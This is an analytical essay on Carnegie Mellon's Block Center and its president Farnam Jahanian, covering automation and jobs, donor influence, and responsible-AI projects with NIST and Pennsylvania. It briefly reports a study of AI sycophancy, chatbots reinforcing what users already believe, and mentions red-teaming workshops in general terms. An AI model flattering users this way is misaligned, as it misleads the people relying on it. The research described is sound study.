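# Farnam Jahanian, the Block Center and responsible AI at Carnegie Mellon

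## How the Block Center was founded, and Jahanian's part in it

Farnam Jahanian is a computer scientist and the tenth president of Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), a private research university in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania. CMU has worked on artificial intelligence for longer than almost any other university, and its researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon helped found the field. In his *Inauguration Address* (2018), Jahanian listed some milestones in this history: a computer science department in 1965, the first robotics institute at an American university in 1979, and a college of computer science in 1988. He argues that a university with this record must also study how its technology affects people, and soften the effects where it can.

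At CMU, the Block Center for Technology and Society does much of that work. The center, which studies the economic, organizational and policy effects of new technology, is part of Heinz College, CMU's college of information systems and public policy. Its researchers first studied the future of work (how technology changes jobs, skills and pay) and later turned to responsible AI, the effort to make AI systems fair, transparent and accountable.

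Jahanian left Iran for Texas as a teenager and earned his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin. He then worked at IBM and, from 1993, taught at the University of Michigan, where he specialized in distributed computing and network security. In 2001 he co-founded the network security company Arbor Networks. From 2011 to 2014 he led the computing directorate of the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds basic research, and oversaw a budget of more than $900 million, according to his official Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) biography. He came to CMU in 2014 as vice president for research, served as provost (the chief academic officer) from 2015 to 2017, and became interim president in July 2017. The trustees voted unanimously to make his appointment permanent, and CMU announced the decision on 8 March 2018.

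### The gift and the opening

The Block Center's money arrived two weeks before that vote became public. On 22 February 2018, at an event in San Francisco for alumni and supporters, Carnegie Mellon University, in *Carnegie Mellon Launches Block Center to Examine Societal Impact of Emerging Technologies* (2018), announced a "lead" gift of $15 million from Keith Block and his wife, Suzanne Kelley. Block was vice chairman, president and chief operating officer of Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, and Kelley was a vice president at the software company Oracle. (CMU's website now gives Block's title in that announcement as co-CEO, a post he reached only later; the press release that Carnegie Mellon University issued on the day has the earlier one.)

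Block had earned two degrees at Carnegie Mellon in 1984, sat on its board of trustees, and had long served on the advisory board of the dean of Heinz College, Ramayya Krishnan, who became the center's founding faculty director. Researchers were to start by studying work and wages at every skill level and turn their findings into policy recommendations.

Jahanian's visible part in the announcement was a short statement in which he thanked the donors and said that foreseeing and addressing the challenges technology poses was a critical focus of CMU's work. The center opened under his presidency. The gift was made in 2018, but the Block Center's *About Us* dates the founding to 2019.

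He continued to speak for the center. When Krishnan's departure as director became public in 2025, Carnegie Mellon University quoted Jahanian as saying that Krishnan had been instrumental in shaping the center's "identity and influence from day one." That seems about right. Block and Kelley paid for the center, Krishnan built it, and faculty members did the research. Jahanian led the university that took the gift and publicly supported the center, but CMU doesn't credit him with the idea or the research agenda in its account of the founding.

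### The argument of the inaugural address

Jahanian's own contribution was more to the reasoning behind the center. He gave his inaugural address on 26 October 2018, eight months after the gift. Block also spoke that morning, and Jahanian thanked him by name, but Jahanian's prepared text did not mention the new center. He argued in general terms for what a university like CMU owes to people outside it.

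Jahanian began by saying that investment in research and education had fed American prosperity since the Second World War, and that CMU now had real influence over how people live, work and communicate. He quoted Simon's view that people are actors in the future, not observers of it. He then turned to responsibility and raised a criticism of his own university. David Brooks, a *New York Times* columnist, had written about Pittsburgh's recovery and warned of a "Carnegie Mellon ... layer of prosperity" that had not reached working-class neighborhoods. Jahanian accepted the point and broadened it, saying that a growing part of the population could not even imagine a way into the new economy.

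Jahanian said that everyone shares responsibility for a future that works for all, and he called this universities' greatest obligation in the modern era. As they break new ground, he said, they must also counter any effects of their work that threaten "human dignity and opportunity." For that reason, CMU's scientists and engineers work with philosophers, artists and economists, with ethicists and policy experts who "will guide our path", and with behavioral scientists who will measure the results.

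The early steps of the argument are hard to dispute, although one newspaper column is weak evidence for a claim about a whole economy. The last step is less convincing.

The collaboration that Jahanian described does not quite address Brooks's complaint, which, as Jahanian reported it, was about who receives the gains. A robotics group could take advice from every ethicist on campus without improving the fortunes of those neighborhoods, which depend on hiring, housing, schooling and taxes. The Block Center is a better answer to Brooks, since part of its mission is to develop policies that spread the benefits of technological change more widely.

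The other reason is power, since ethicists can guide a project only if somebody will change it when they object. Jahanian spoke of the collaboration as something CMU already did, but he described no procedure for it. He mentioned no stage at which an ethicist can hold up a project and no budget that a policy expert controls. American universities do have one body with this kind of authority, the institutional review board, which must approve most federally funded research on human subjects before it begins. But its job is to protect the people who take part in a study, and under federal rules it should not consider the long-range effects of applying what the researchers learn, which is the sort of effect that worried Jahanian.

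Working together can still do some good without a veto. An engineer who hears an objection early, while the design is still easy to change, may well act on it. But this relies on persuasion, and the engineer may decline.

### How the center works

The Block Center also relies on persuasion, backed by small grants. The Block Center's *Our People* lists six staff members: a director, a senior associate director, a program manager, two postdoctoral researchers and a student fellow. Another 115 people, at CMU and partner universities, are affiliates. All six advisors hold posts at CMU. They include Lorrie Cranor, who works on security and privacy, the ethicist Alex John London, the machine-learning researcher Tom Mitchell, and the dean of Heinz College.

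Carnegie Mellon University announced in 2023, in *Steve Wray Named Executive Director for CMU's Block Center*, that Wray would set strategy with faculty leaders and "external advisers", so the center may once have taken advice from a wider group than it does now. The current staff list has no executive director, and the current advisors include nobody from a union, a company or a neighborhood group. Several research teams work with such people as partners in particular projects, which is different from having a say in what the center studies.

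The Block Center's main tool for reaching the faculty is its seed fund, which awards small grants each year to early-stage projects. Under the center's *Call for Proposals* for 2024–25, applicants could request up to $80,000, although past awards had averaged about $50,000. Teams had twelve months to finish, with a brief update due after six months and a final report at the end. According to the center's *Block Seed Fund Awards*, the staff look for applied research that yields insights for public policy, particularly projects that would share the benefits of technology more widely.

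The center chose six projects for 2026–27, described in *Block Announces 2026-2027 Seed Fund Projects and Fellows*. John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann plan to study AI sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to reinforce what a user already believes, in experiments with about 1,500 participants. Holly Wiberg and Peter Zhang are developing a planning method for health systems that treat rural patients at home or remotely. Sarah Fox, Costa Samaras and Emma Strubell will work with residents, policymakers and labor organizations across Pennsylvania on rules for data centers and other AI infrastructure, and intend to produce model ordinances and standards for community benefits.

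Of these, the data-center project comes closest to giving critics power over what gets built, because a town that adopted such an ordinance could hold a developer to it. But the ordinance would not apply to CMU's own laboratories.

The fund is also small. If the six awards for 2026–27 are about $50,000 each, the usual size, the round costs about $300,000. Carnegie Mellon University reports more than $600 million a year in outside research funding, about 2,000 times as much. The comparison is rough because the size of the new awards is an estimate and many CMU researchers study the effects of technology with money from elsewhere. A $50,000 grant is unlikely to change any CMU laboratory's plans, but it can start a study that would otherwise have waited and give the researchers something to show a larger funder or a legislator.

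### Who leads it now

Krishnan stepped down in July 2025 after running the center for more than five years. He had also just finished more than 16 years as dean of Heinz College, which houses the center. Kirsten Martin, previously a professor of technology ethics at the University of Notre Dame, succeeded him as dean on 1 July, as Carnegie Mellon University (2025) had announced in June. She also became the center's interim faculty director.

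The interim period has ended, and the director is now Michael Luca, a professor of economics, technology and policy at Heinz College who studies the design of online information environments. Crow (2026), in *Tech policy is at a crossroads*, reported on 28 September 2026 that Luca was taking over amid growing calls to regulate AI. Luca said that whatever policymakers decide, society needs a clearer view of what a policy does once it is in force, and he hopes the center can provide it. This looks like a change of emphasis from 2018, when CMU promised new policy recommendations. A center with six staff members and no authority over engineers may have a better chance of being useful by evaluating policies than by recommending them, because measuring a law's effects does not require anyone's permission to shape a product.

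### A technology executive's money

Block made his career in software sales, at Oracle and then at Salesforce, and the center named after him studies, among other things, the harm that technology can do. People in medicine have long asked whether money from an industry biases research, and people in computing have begun asking more recently. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared the way large technology companies fund universities with the earlier conduct of the tobacco industry. They argued that funding helps a company look socially responsible and influence the events and decisions of the universities it supports. It can also steer the questions that individual scientists ask and help a company find academics who are receptive to its views. This can happen without anyone suppressing a paper, because a researcher who hopes for another grant can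 drop an awkward question without being told to.

Some of the conditions they describe were present at CMU. Block was on the board of trustees in 2018, to which the president answers, and he advised the dean who became the center's first director. The center also takes technological change more or less for granted and aims to study how to share the gains. A proposal to show that some technology should not exist at all would fit poorly with that aim. But Jahanian's address has the same slant, and one would expect it at a university that depends so much on engineering, so it would be a mistake to attribute the slant to the donor.

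There are decent reasons to doubt this worry. Block and Kelley gave as individuals, whereas the Abdallas wrote about companies with products to defend. The center lists neither donor among its staff or advisors. A completed gift gives a donor less influence than a grant that comes up for renewal each year, and awards of $50,000 are too small for a professor's career to depend on them. The research also needs funding from somewhere, and government agencies have their own priorities. There is no known allegation that Block or Kelley interfered with any of the center's work.

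The center's choice of subjects is also some evidence of its independence, though limited. It scheduled a public meeting in Washington on 29 September 2026 about recommendation algorithms, the systems that decide which posts, products and videos people see. The program for the Block Center's *Tech Policy Forum* (2026) included a panel on competition and platform power and another on young users. Large consumer platforms might not welcome either discussion. But Salesforce sells software to businesses, so neither topic is very close to the trade in which Block made his name. A critical study of the software that companies use to manage their sales staff would be a harder test of the center's independence.

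The terms of the gift would be better evidence than any list of topics. In its 2018 announcement, CMU stated the gift's amount and purpose, but not who would choose the research subjects or whether the donors would have a say in appointing the director.

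## Automation and jobs: Jahanian's claims and the center's projects

The Block Center's first subject was work. Jahanian had set out his own views on it a month before Block and Kelley's gift, in *4 ways universities are driving innovation* (Jahanian, 2018), an article for the World Economic Forum. He returned to the subject in August 2018, when he discussed vocational training and community colleges with the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*, and again in a keynote at MIT in February 2019 and a second Forum article in 2020. He mainly recommends education. The center has also worked with unions and paid for job training, and those projects suggest that education alone would leave much unsolved.

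### What Jahanian expects

In 2018, Jahanian was more worried about inequality than mass unemployment. He wrote that the American labor market had absorbed huge changes in technology before, but that people with less education had seen their real incomes fall since the early 1970s. He expected the next wave to widen the gap.

Two years later, in *How higher education can adapt to the future of work*, Jahanian (2020) cited an estimate by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that 14% of jobs in its member states were highly automatable and that technology would radically transform another 32%. He also expected new industries and jobs, some of which no one could yet imagine, and great prosperity in the long run.

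Jahanian thinks the skills that will last are creativity, critical thinking, complex communication and the ability to approach a problem from several sides. He called these "non-automatable" and predicted that they would become more valuable as automation spread. He was writing almost three years before ChatGPT appeared, and his confident division between what machines can do and what people can do was wrong. Software now drafts essays, makes pictures and holds conversations. The skills he listed still have value, since somebody has to decide whether a fluent draft is true.

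He wanted universities to offer "T-shaped" degrees, in which students learn one field deeply and also learn to work across others. He also wanted teaching to make more use of AI-based tools that adapt to each learner, and CMU had released some of its own software for this for free in 2019. He thought research universities should work more closely with community colleges. He suggested that companies treat training as a long-term investment and that governments encourage it through the tax system. He also raised the idea of income share agreements, under which students receive financial aid and later pay back a percentage of what they earn.

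### The claim about jobs that do not yet exist

In his inaugural address, Jahanian told CMU's students that, according to "one recent study", about two-thirds of the jobs they would hold in their lives did not yet exist. He said this had "dramatic and immediate implications" for their education. Eighteen days earlier, in a letter to the university's supporters (Carnegie Mellon University's *October 2018 Edition*, 2018), he had made a similar claim about the share of students rather than the share of jobs, writing that two-thirds of current students would ultimately work in jobs that did not yet exist. He did not name the study either time.

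The two versions differ more than they seem to. Suppose that 90 students each hold ten jobs over their lives, and that the only jobs of a new kind are the last ones held by 60 of them. The letter would be right, because two-thirds of the students ended up in new work. But only 60 of the 900 jobs, or about 7%, would be new, so the address's figure would be ten times too high.

The most likely source is the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs* (2016), which cites a "popular estimate" that 65% of children then entering primary school would end up in completely new types of job. Jahanian was writing for the Forum by 2018 and the wording of his letter is close to the report's, but the figure circulated widely and he may have seen it elsewhere. The report's only reference for the figure is "Shift Happens", a series of online videos by Karl Fisch and Scott McLeod. The figure did not come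 from the Forum's survey of 371 companies for the report.

The videos don't support it either. In *A Field Guide to "Jobs that Don't Exist Yet"*, Doxtdator (2017) traced the claim and found that the videos made a different one, that the ten jobs most in demand in 2010 had not existed in 2004. Fisch got that claim from Ian Jukes, who had written it down at a 2006 speech by Richard Riley, formerly Bill Clinton's education secretary. Doxtdator also found a 1957 version with no number, in which the chairman of an insurance company told a conference on high schools that young people would fill many jobs that did not yet exist.

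Davidson (2017), in *65% of Future Jobs Haven't Been Invented Yet?*, explained how she had come to popularize the figure in a 2011 book. She had read it in a futurist's book and traced his citation to an Australian website. She later tried to reach the people behind the study without success, and the website disappeared. She stopped using the figure in about 2012. When Betsy DeVos, then the US education secretary, repeated it in 2017, the education news site Chalkbeat looked for evidence. Chalkbeat's *To back up claim that schools must change, DeVos cites made-up statistic* (2017), published eleven months before Jahanian's address, reported that nobody had pointed to any credible research behind the figure.

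So the claim does not hold as he stated it. If he took the figure from the Forum, he also applied it to the wrong age group, since it was about children who entered primary school in 2016, and they were about eight years old when he used it for university students.

### How much work is new

A number with no source can still turn out to be about right, and economists have since measured something close to it. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, compared successive editions of the index of job titles that the US Census Bureau uses to sort people's descriptions of their work. They estimated that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940. (One of the four authors, Anna Salomons, is an affiliate of the Block Center, according to the center's Impact Report, its own account of its work from 2019 to 2024.)

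The 60% figure took 78 years to reach, far longer than anyone's career, so it supports Jahanian less than it first appears to. New titles also often describe existing activities. "Sommelier" entered the index in 2010, though people had long been recommending wine in restaurants. The Bureau adds a title once enough people report it, so the method counts growing specialties as well as newly invented jobs.

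The 60% is also an estimate, because the researchers did not know how many people held each title. They assumed that workers were spread evenly across the titles in an occupation. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, they counted 5% of its workers as doing new work.

The same four economists have since replaced this assumption with direct evidence. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) used confidential census surveys in which people describe their own jobs, and matched each description to the nearest title in the index. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary of the same title, 18% of US workers between 2011 and 2023 were in jobs introduced since 1970. Some of the drop from 60% comes from starting the count thirty years later, and the better method probably accounts for some of the rest.

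The 18% is the more useful figure because it covers 40 to 50 years, about the length of a working life. Using it still favors the claim in the inaugural address, because someone who graduated in 2018 would meet very few new kinds of job at first and more later. If the share rose steadily from nothing to 18%, the average over a career would be about 9%. Workers under 30 are the most likely to be in new work, so the figure for graduates should be somewhat higher, but it would have to be more than seven times as high to reach two-thirds. In the recent data, workers with advanced degrees were only 2.9 percentage points more likely than high school graduates to be in new work.

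All this evidence is about the past, and AI may create and destroy kinds of work faster than earlier technologies did, so the next 50 years are uncertain. But that uncertainty isn't evidence for a number that can't be traced to a study.

Jahanian's case for flexible education does not need it. People may keep the same job title while their work is transformed, as Davidson argued with the example of a New York taxi driver who now drives for Uber, with no benefits and no set hours. The OECD estimate that Jahanian cited in 2020 describes this kind of change and is a better basis for his argument.

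The research also supports Jahanian on inequality. Autor and colleagues found that between 1940 and 1980 a substantial share of new work appeared in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since 1980 it has appeared mainly in highly paid professions and, for people without a college education, in low-paid personal and health services. Inventions that automate tasks also seem to have reduced demand for workers more since 1980 than before, while inventions that extend what workers can produce have not raised it any more than they used to. The researchers caution that their measures are too coarse to settle this last point.

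It is less clear that teaching people the right skills would reverse the pattern. New work pays better than similar existing work, and Autor and colleagues attribute this to expertise that is both necessary and scarce. The premium shrinks as more people learn the skill. This raises a doubt about Jahanian's plan, because if every university teaches critical thinking and communication, those skills may remain necessary without being scarce. Demand also matters. The US government commissioned large factories during the Second World War, and these slightly increased new work in the counties that got them. In 1950, the share of workers in new kinds of job was 0.35 percentage points higher there than in similar counties elsewhere.

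### Young workers in 2026

Jahanian expected automation to be hardest on the least educated. Generative AI may be changing who is at risk, because the jobs most exposed to it include many that new graduates take, such as programming.

The evidence so far is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. (The Impact Report lists Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, as a member of the Block Center's advisory board, though he is not among its current advisors.) *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible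 fall in the total number employed. In Canada, the national statistics agency found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reported that youth hiring had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI.

These results are compatible. Employers who are unsure what AI will do may stop recruiting juniors long before they dismiss anyone, which would fit both the French and American patterns. The Canadian result suggests that a weak market for young workers can have other causes, and a gap between exposed and unexposed jobs might partly reflect other differences between them. It seems reasonable to think that AI is already making some first jobs harder to get, but it is too early to say how many.

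If so, education alone may not solve the problem, because a graduate with every skill on Jahanian's list still needs an employer willing to hire a beginner.

### A say in how the technology works

Doxtdator quotes an exchange on this from 2015. The journalist Gillian Tett had asked a group of chief executives at Davos what should be done about globalization, technology and inequality, and they answered, "education, education, and a bit of digital inclusion." The economist Paul Krugman thought this answer was popular because it spares the rich from higher taxes and executives from dealing with unions.

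Jahanian published both articles for the same annual meeting, and the criticism partly applies to them. In 2020 he made recommendations for companies and the tax system, but he did not mention unions or any other way for workers to influence the technology they use. This omission is not very significant, since a university president will naturally recommend what universities can supply. The Block Center has done work that covers what he left out.

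In 2020 and 2021, its researchers held workshops and interviews with UNITE HERE, the union that represents hotel workers. They looked at software that assigns rooms to housekeepers and at an automatic bartender, both of which made more work for some of the staff.

Automation can create extra work for employees. Software that ranks hotel rooms by how soon guests need them can send a housekeeper with a heavy cart back and forth along a corridor instead of from door to door. Somebody has to stock and clean a machine that pours drinks, and deal with customers who get the wrong one. Forecasts like the OECD's sort jobs by how much of the work a machine could do, and can easily miss the tasks the machine creates.

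Workshops and interviews are a good way to find such problems, but the project can't show how many hotels have them or whether the extra work outweighs the work saved across a whole staff. It does show a kind of harm that retraining would not fix, since a housekeeper with excellent communication skills still has the same cart and the same route. A change to the software would help, as would a contract that limits how a hotel may use it.

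The center worked with IATSE, the union of stage and film crews, on contracts. In 2024, faculty members prepared a framework on AI for the union while it was negotiating with the film and television producers. The new agreement took effect that August. Under one provision, an employer may not require a worker to write prompts for an AI system if this would displace another worker covered by the contract.

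The center advised the union in a negotiation that went on to produce limits on AI, but it is hard to say how much CMU contributed to them. IATSE had published its own AI principles in 2023, before the framework existed. That same year, Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike and won AI terms that gave the crews a precedent. The faculty may well have helped the negotiators make more precise demands. Crediting the framework with a particular clause, however, would require either the union's proposals from before and after it arrived or a negotiator's confirmation that the clause came from it.

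Even so, the IATSE work went further than anything Jahanian proposed in his articles, because a contract clause binds the employer and workers can file a grievance if the employer ignores it. The main limit of bargaining is that only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union. It also protects people who already have jobs better than it helps those looking for their first.

### Training and the first job

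The center's robotics program is the closest of the three projects to Jahanian's remedy. According to the Impact Report, the program gave over $1.4 million to 18 partners in southwestern Pennsylvania to train people for work with robots. That averages about $78,000 per partner, somewhat more than a typical award from the center's seed fund.

The Impact Report gives the number of trainees as "over 600" in one place and "815+" in another. The higher figure may have a later cut-off date, or one figure might count everyone who enrolled and the other only those who finished. If the partners spent no other money on the trainees, the cost per person is about $2,300 on the lower count and $1,700 on the higher. Either amount would be low for training that led to a decent job.

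But both figures count people trained, and one conclusion of a workforce conference the center held in October 2024 was that the quality of a person's first placement often matters more than the training. A conference's conclusion is weaker evidence than a trial that compares similar people in different placements, and good employers may choose the stronger candidates. The conclusion is still plausible, because people learn much of a trade on the job, and a technician who goes from a robotics course to a warehouse with no robots will soon forget what the course taught.

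If the conclusion is right, a training program should fund a partner with a firm promise of jobs from local manufacturers before one with a better curriculum and no employers. Jahanian praised a roughly similar program in his 2018 article. The West Philadelphia Skills Initiative, in which Drexel University and the University of Pennsylvania are partners, trains local residents for jobs that do not need a bachelor's degree. Jahanian reported that it had placed more than 120 people since 2010. That is fewer than 20 a year, which suggests that progress is slow when measured by jobs rather than enrollments.

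The same test would be possible in Pittsburgh. Pennsylvania employers report wages to the state every quarter for unemployment insurance, and with the trainees' consent the center could compare their earnings before and after the course with those of applicants who did not get a place.

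## The Responsible AI initiative and rules for government use of AI

The Block Center's Responsible AI initiative has done much of its work on public systems, such as those that some governments buy to decide which reports of child abuse to investigate or who should get housing first. A person who dislikes how a county ranks applicants for housing usually has nowhere else to apply.

CMU launched the initiative in the spring of 2022. *Responsible AI Initiative launches at Carnegie Mellon University following panel discussion* (2022), a notice in the Observer-Reporter, a western Pennsylvania newspaper, is dated 4 April. Three professors led the initiative. Jodi Forlizzi studies automation at work, including in hotels. Rayid Ghani builds AI systems with government agencies and nonprofits. Hoda Heidari tries to turn the fairness goals of public policy into measures that software developers can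 use. All nine members of the advisory council came from CMU.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Responsible AI Initiative at CMU* sets out four aims: to turn research into policy, work with communities, train students and staff, and develop tools with outside partners. The second aim includes "co-designing" with local people, which would give them more influence than a consultation does.

The speakers at the launch came from the White House, a foundation, CMU and Salesforce, Keith Block's former company. According to the technology news site Technical.ly, Ghani told the audience that the initiative was "not about developing AI for the sake of AI" but about people and communities. Paula Goldman of Salesforce said the company's habit of seeking ethical advice was one reason it had not sold facial recognition.

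Heidari was more critical. She said that recent efforts to involve the public in designing AI were "limited in scope", because developers often ask for input from communities they have no relationship with. She thought researchers should first work out how to build those relationships.

### Two ways of asking the public

Her criticism applies quite well to one of the projects that the center's seed fund supported, and much less to another.

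The first, ParticipAI, is a survey method for finding out which uses of AI ordinary people want and which they fear. Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried it on 295 Americans recruited online in *Particip-AI*. They aimed for 30 people in each of ten groups, defined by ethnicity and age, so that the answers would not come mostly from young white people.

Each participant read about two imaginary technologies. "Tech-X" resembled the chatbots of the time, and "Tech-X 10" was a version from five to ten years later with expert knowledge. Participants listed tasks for both and chose the task they thought AI would change most. They described the benefits of an AI application for that task, the harm it could do if someone misused it, and the harm it could do if it worked badly. Then they described the good and bad effects of never building it and decided whether it should exist.

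About 86% of participants thought that something like Tech-X should exist, and 83% wanted their chosen use to go ahead. When they thought about misuse, 35% mentioned social and psychological harm, such as manipulation, and 33% mentioned economic harm. For poor performance, they mentioned physical harm much more often. Some also worried that a faulty medical AI system would make people distrust doctors as well as AI.

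The best predictor of whether participants wanted a use developed was how much harm they expected from going without it. Mun and colleagues argue that risk assessments should therefore consider what happens if nobody builds a system. This advice is sensible, but the finding supports it less than it seems to. Someone who already wants an application will naturally say that its absence would do harm. Participants also answered the questions about going without it immediately before making their final decision, so those answers were fresh in their minds.

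The high approval rates also call for caution, because the survey introduced Tech-X by listing what it could do without mentioning any failures, and participants later judged their own ideas. They were most likely to reject uses that affected work (28%), which would fit the worries about automation that the Block Center started with. But the percentages imply only about nine rejections out of 32 such uses.

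ParticipAI is fair in that it asks a wide range of people, but it does not make anyone accountable to them, since no developer has to read the answers. It is also close to what Heidari described, because the researchers surveyed strangers, who typically spent 25 minutes answering and earned about $4.

CommunityAI began when representatives of the local homeless community approached two researchers about an algorithm that their county had used for more than three years to rank people for housing. Two people who worked with homeless residents co-authored the resulting paper. They collected 45 accounts of people the algorithm had harmed, and the team sorted these into seven types of failure.

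According to *AI Failure Cards* (Tang, Zhi and colleagues, 2024), county staff check that an applicant is eligible and run the algorithm on personal data the county already holds. The algorithm estimates how likely the person is, if they remain without housing for the next 12 months, to visit an emergency room more than four times, enter a mental hospital at Medicaid's expense, or go to jail. The resulting score determines the person's place on the waiting list.

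These events are only stand-ins for need. One participant pointed out that homeless people avoid emergency rooms because of the cost, which lowers their scores. Others distrust psychiatric hospitals after bad experiences there. A man from another county said the algorithm misjudged him because the local county had no records about him. Even an algorithm that predicted hospital visits perfectly could be unfair to all of these people.

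The team turned each type of failure into a short comic strip, partly because some participants had trouble reading. They showed the strips to 22 people: 11 who had been homeless, eight frontline workers and three policy advocates. Each earned $60 for a session of about an hour and a half.

One worker suggested counting visits to street medical teams the same way as hospital visits, since those teams already keep records. An advocate wanted regular audits of the data the algorithm uses. Some frontline workers had already written their own assessment sheet, which they hoped to use to challenge scores. Others questioned the whole approach, and one participant said the county should open more shelters and hospitals instead.

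The workshops also showed that when a system offered no good way to appeal, a worker who could neither explain nor overturn a low score would tell the applicant, "Sorry, we just have too many people waiting." This is kinder than telling people they do not qualify, but it hides the score's role, and applicants can't dispute a score they don't know about.

Tang and colleagues concluded that the cards helped participants understand the failures. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because they relied on what people said in the sessions and did not test anyone's understanding before and after. The proposals are more valuable because a county could check many of them against its own records, though the team had little power to make the county do so. The Block Center deserves only part of the credit, since it was one of several funders, along with the National Science Foundation and the accounting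 firm PwC.

### The work with NIST

The initiative's other route to influence was the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary guidance for organizations on assigning responsibility for AI risks, identifying them in the setting where a system will be used, measuring them, and acting on the results.

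The guidance is general, so users must work out much of how to apply it. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU and NIST Team To Manage AI Risk* describes a workshop the initiative held with NIST on this in July 2023. Officials and business leaders met CMU researchers, and the Block Center offered to fund faculty projects that came out of the discussions. Heidari said the money would support work on particular uses of AI and on risks such as bias, loss of privacy and lack of transparency.

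A second workshop, in February 2024, covered red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail before its users or attackers do. Red-teaming can find faults but can't show that none remain. Which faults it finds also depends on the testers, since a security expert might never think to test how the system handles a homeless man whose records are in another county.

On 24 September 2024, NIST awarded CMU $6 million for the AI Measurement Science and Engineering Cooperative Research Center (AIMSEC). Ramayya Krishnan, then the Block Center's director, led the research, and the Block Center became a partner.

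AIMSEC's *Our Approach* divides evaluation into four phases. Developers first define what the system is for and what data it needs, then test the model on existing data, have experts attack it, and finally try it out with real users and communities. The housing algorithm shows why the first and last phases matter. A test on existing data would compare its predictions with recorded hospital visits, and it might do well even if it misjudged people who stay away from hospitals, because they have no visits on record.

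Federal policy changed soon after the award. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI. That July, his administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

AIMSEC survived and still describes itself as a joint center with NIST. In 2025 it ran webinars on evaluating AI in finance and health care. In September 2026, according to AIMSEC, it introduced MARS, an open-source environment for testing AI systems. In October, Krishnan and two colleagues proposed a national network of accredited sites for testing software safely, to help organizations that cannot afford to do this themselves. AIMSEC and Microsoft Research also planned a two-day workshop that month for 120 people on evaluating AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

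Fairness is less prominent in this work than it was at the start. When CMU announced the award, it listed fairness, accountability and transparency among the NIST priorities that the center would serve. AIMSEC's *Measuring & Managing AI Risk* now describes the aim as systems that are "reliable, resilient, and trustworthy", and fairness is not among its stated goals. Washington may not be the cause, since AI agents and security have become more urgent for technical reasons, and AIMSEC's list of faculty publications for 2025 includes a paper on public participation in governing algorithms. Hong Shen, who leads CommunityAI, co-wrote that paper.

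The Responsible AI initiative changed too. The Block Center now calls it a "focus area", but Carnegie Mellon University's *Responsible AI* still describes it further down as a university-wide initiative, so the new name alone means little. The change in what it offers the public is more important. The description no longer includes the original aim of co-designing with communities, and the center instead highlights "AI 101", a program that teaches union members, journalists and officials about AI's effects on society. Such teaching is useful, but it gives people less influence over a system than helping to design it would.

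The seed fund still supports research on AI's social effects, but the items that the center lists as recent AI news date from 2023 and 2024. Much of the work seems to have moved to AIMSEC, which has been active through 2026 and has Krishnan as its research director.

### Proposals for Congress

The faculty leaders made their most specific proposals in Washington in 2023. On 12 September, Krishnan told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should require all federal agencies to use the NIST framework when they design, buy or run AI systems. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Dean Testifies Before Senate Subcommittee on the Need for Transparency* lists this first among his four recommendations. The requirement would have made voluntary guidance mandatory for agencies, although an agency can follow a process carefully and still choose a bad system.

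Ghani testified two days later at a hearing on how government buys AI. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Artificial Intelligence Experts Brief Policymakers*, he was asked how the government should monitor its purchases and proposed auditing the values a system is meant to achieve, how its developers built it, and how it interacts with people. An agency has more power over a supplier before it signs a contract than afterwards, so the purchase is a good time to ask about these things.

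Forlizzi briefed senators on AI in the workforce and gave them four recommendations for making AI "work for workers", a subject related to her research on hotels.

### Pennsylvania's executive order

Less than a week after Ghani's testimony, Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro signed an executive order setting the state's own rules on generative AI. He signed it at CMU on 20 September 2023, with Jahanian as host. Pittsburgh's public radio station, WESA, reported in *Shapiro signs executive order establishing board to guide the state's use* (2023) that Maine had moved to ban its agencies from using AI. Shapiro instead wanted Pennsylvania's employees to learn to use it within limits.

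*Executive Order 2023-19* (Shapiro, 2023) set up a twelve-member Generative AI Governing Board and a working group to update technology policies and train staff. The board reviews possible uses of generative AI and recommends guidance on how agencies should design, buy and deploy it. It must apply ten values, listed in the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *One Year After Governor Shapiro Signed Executive Order*, which include equity and fairness, privacy, safety and transparency, but also innovation and adaptability. These values can conflict, as when a promising tool needs sensitive data, so the board must use judgment in applying them.

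The Block Center's role was advisory. *CMU Artificial Intelligence Experts Brief Policymakers*, by Hartle, Henninger and Kerwin, reports that under an agreement announced at the signing, the state would draw on CMU's faculty for help with the board's work and for research on generative AI. Later that month the state made a similar arrangement with Pennsylvania State University. Both universities were advising a board whose own job was largely to make recommendations. CMU may have influenced the rules, but the state has published nothing that identifies a rule as coming from CMU.

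The state then ran a pilot in which employees used OpenAI's ChatGPT. Shapiro returned to CMU on 21 March 2025 to present the results. The state reported that participants saved an average of 95 minutes on the days they used ChatGPT. Trotter (2025), in *Shapiro touts AI program for state employees during visit to Carnegie Mellon*, wrote that more employees would get more AI tools from 1 June. The state has since announced a further collaboration with CMU.

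Time saved is only part of the answer to Ghani's first question, about what a system is supposed to achieve. An employee benefits from drafting letters faster, but the resident who receives one needs to know whether it is correct and whom to call if it isn't. Error rates, complaints and the number of decisions that staff had to reverse would be better evidence of whether the state had kept to its ten values.

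CMU also has ties to the supplier, OpenAI. Zico Kolter, a professor affiliated with AIMSEC, has served on its board. He joined after the pilot began, and there is no evidence that this affected the university's advice, but the connection is still a reason for the state to have someone other than CMU evaluate the results.

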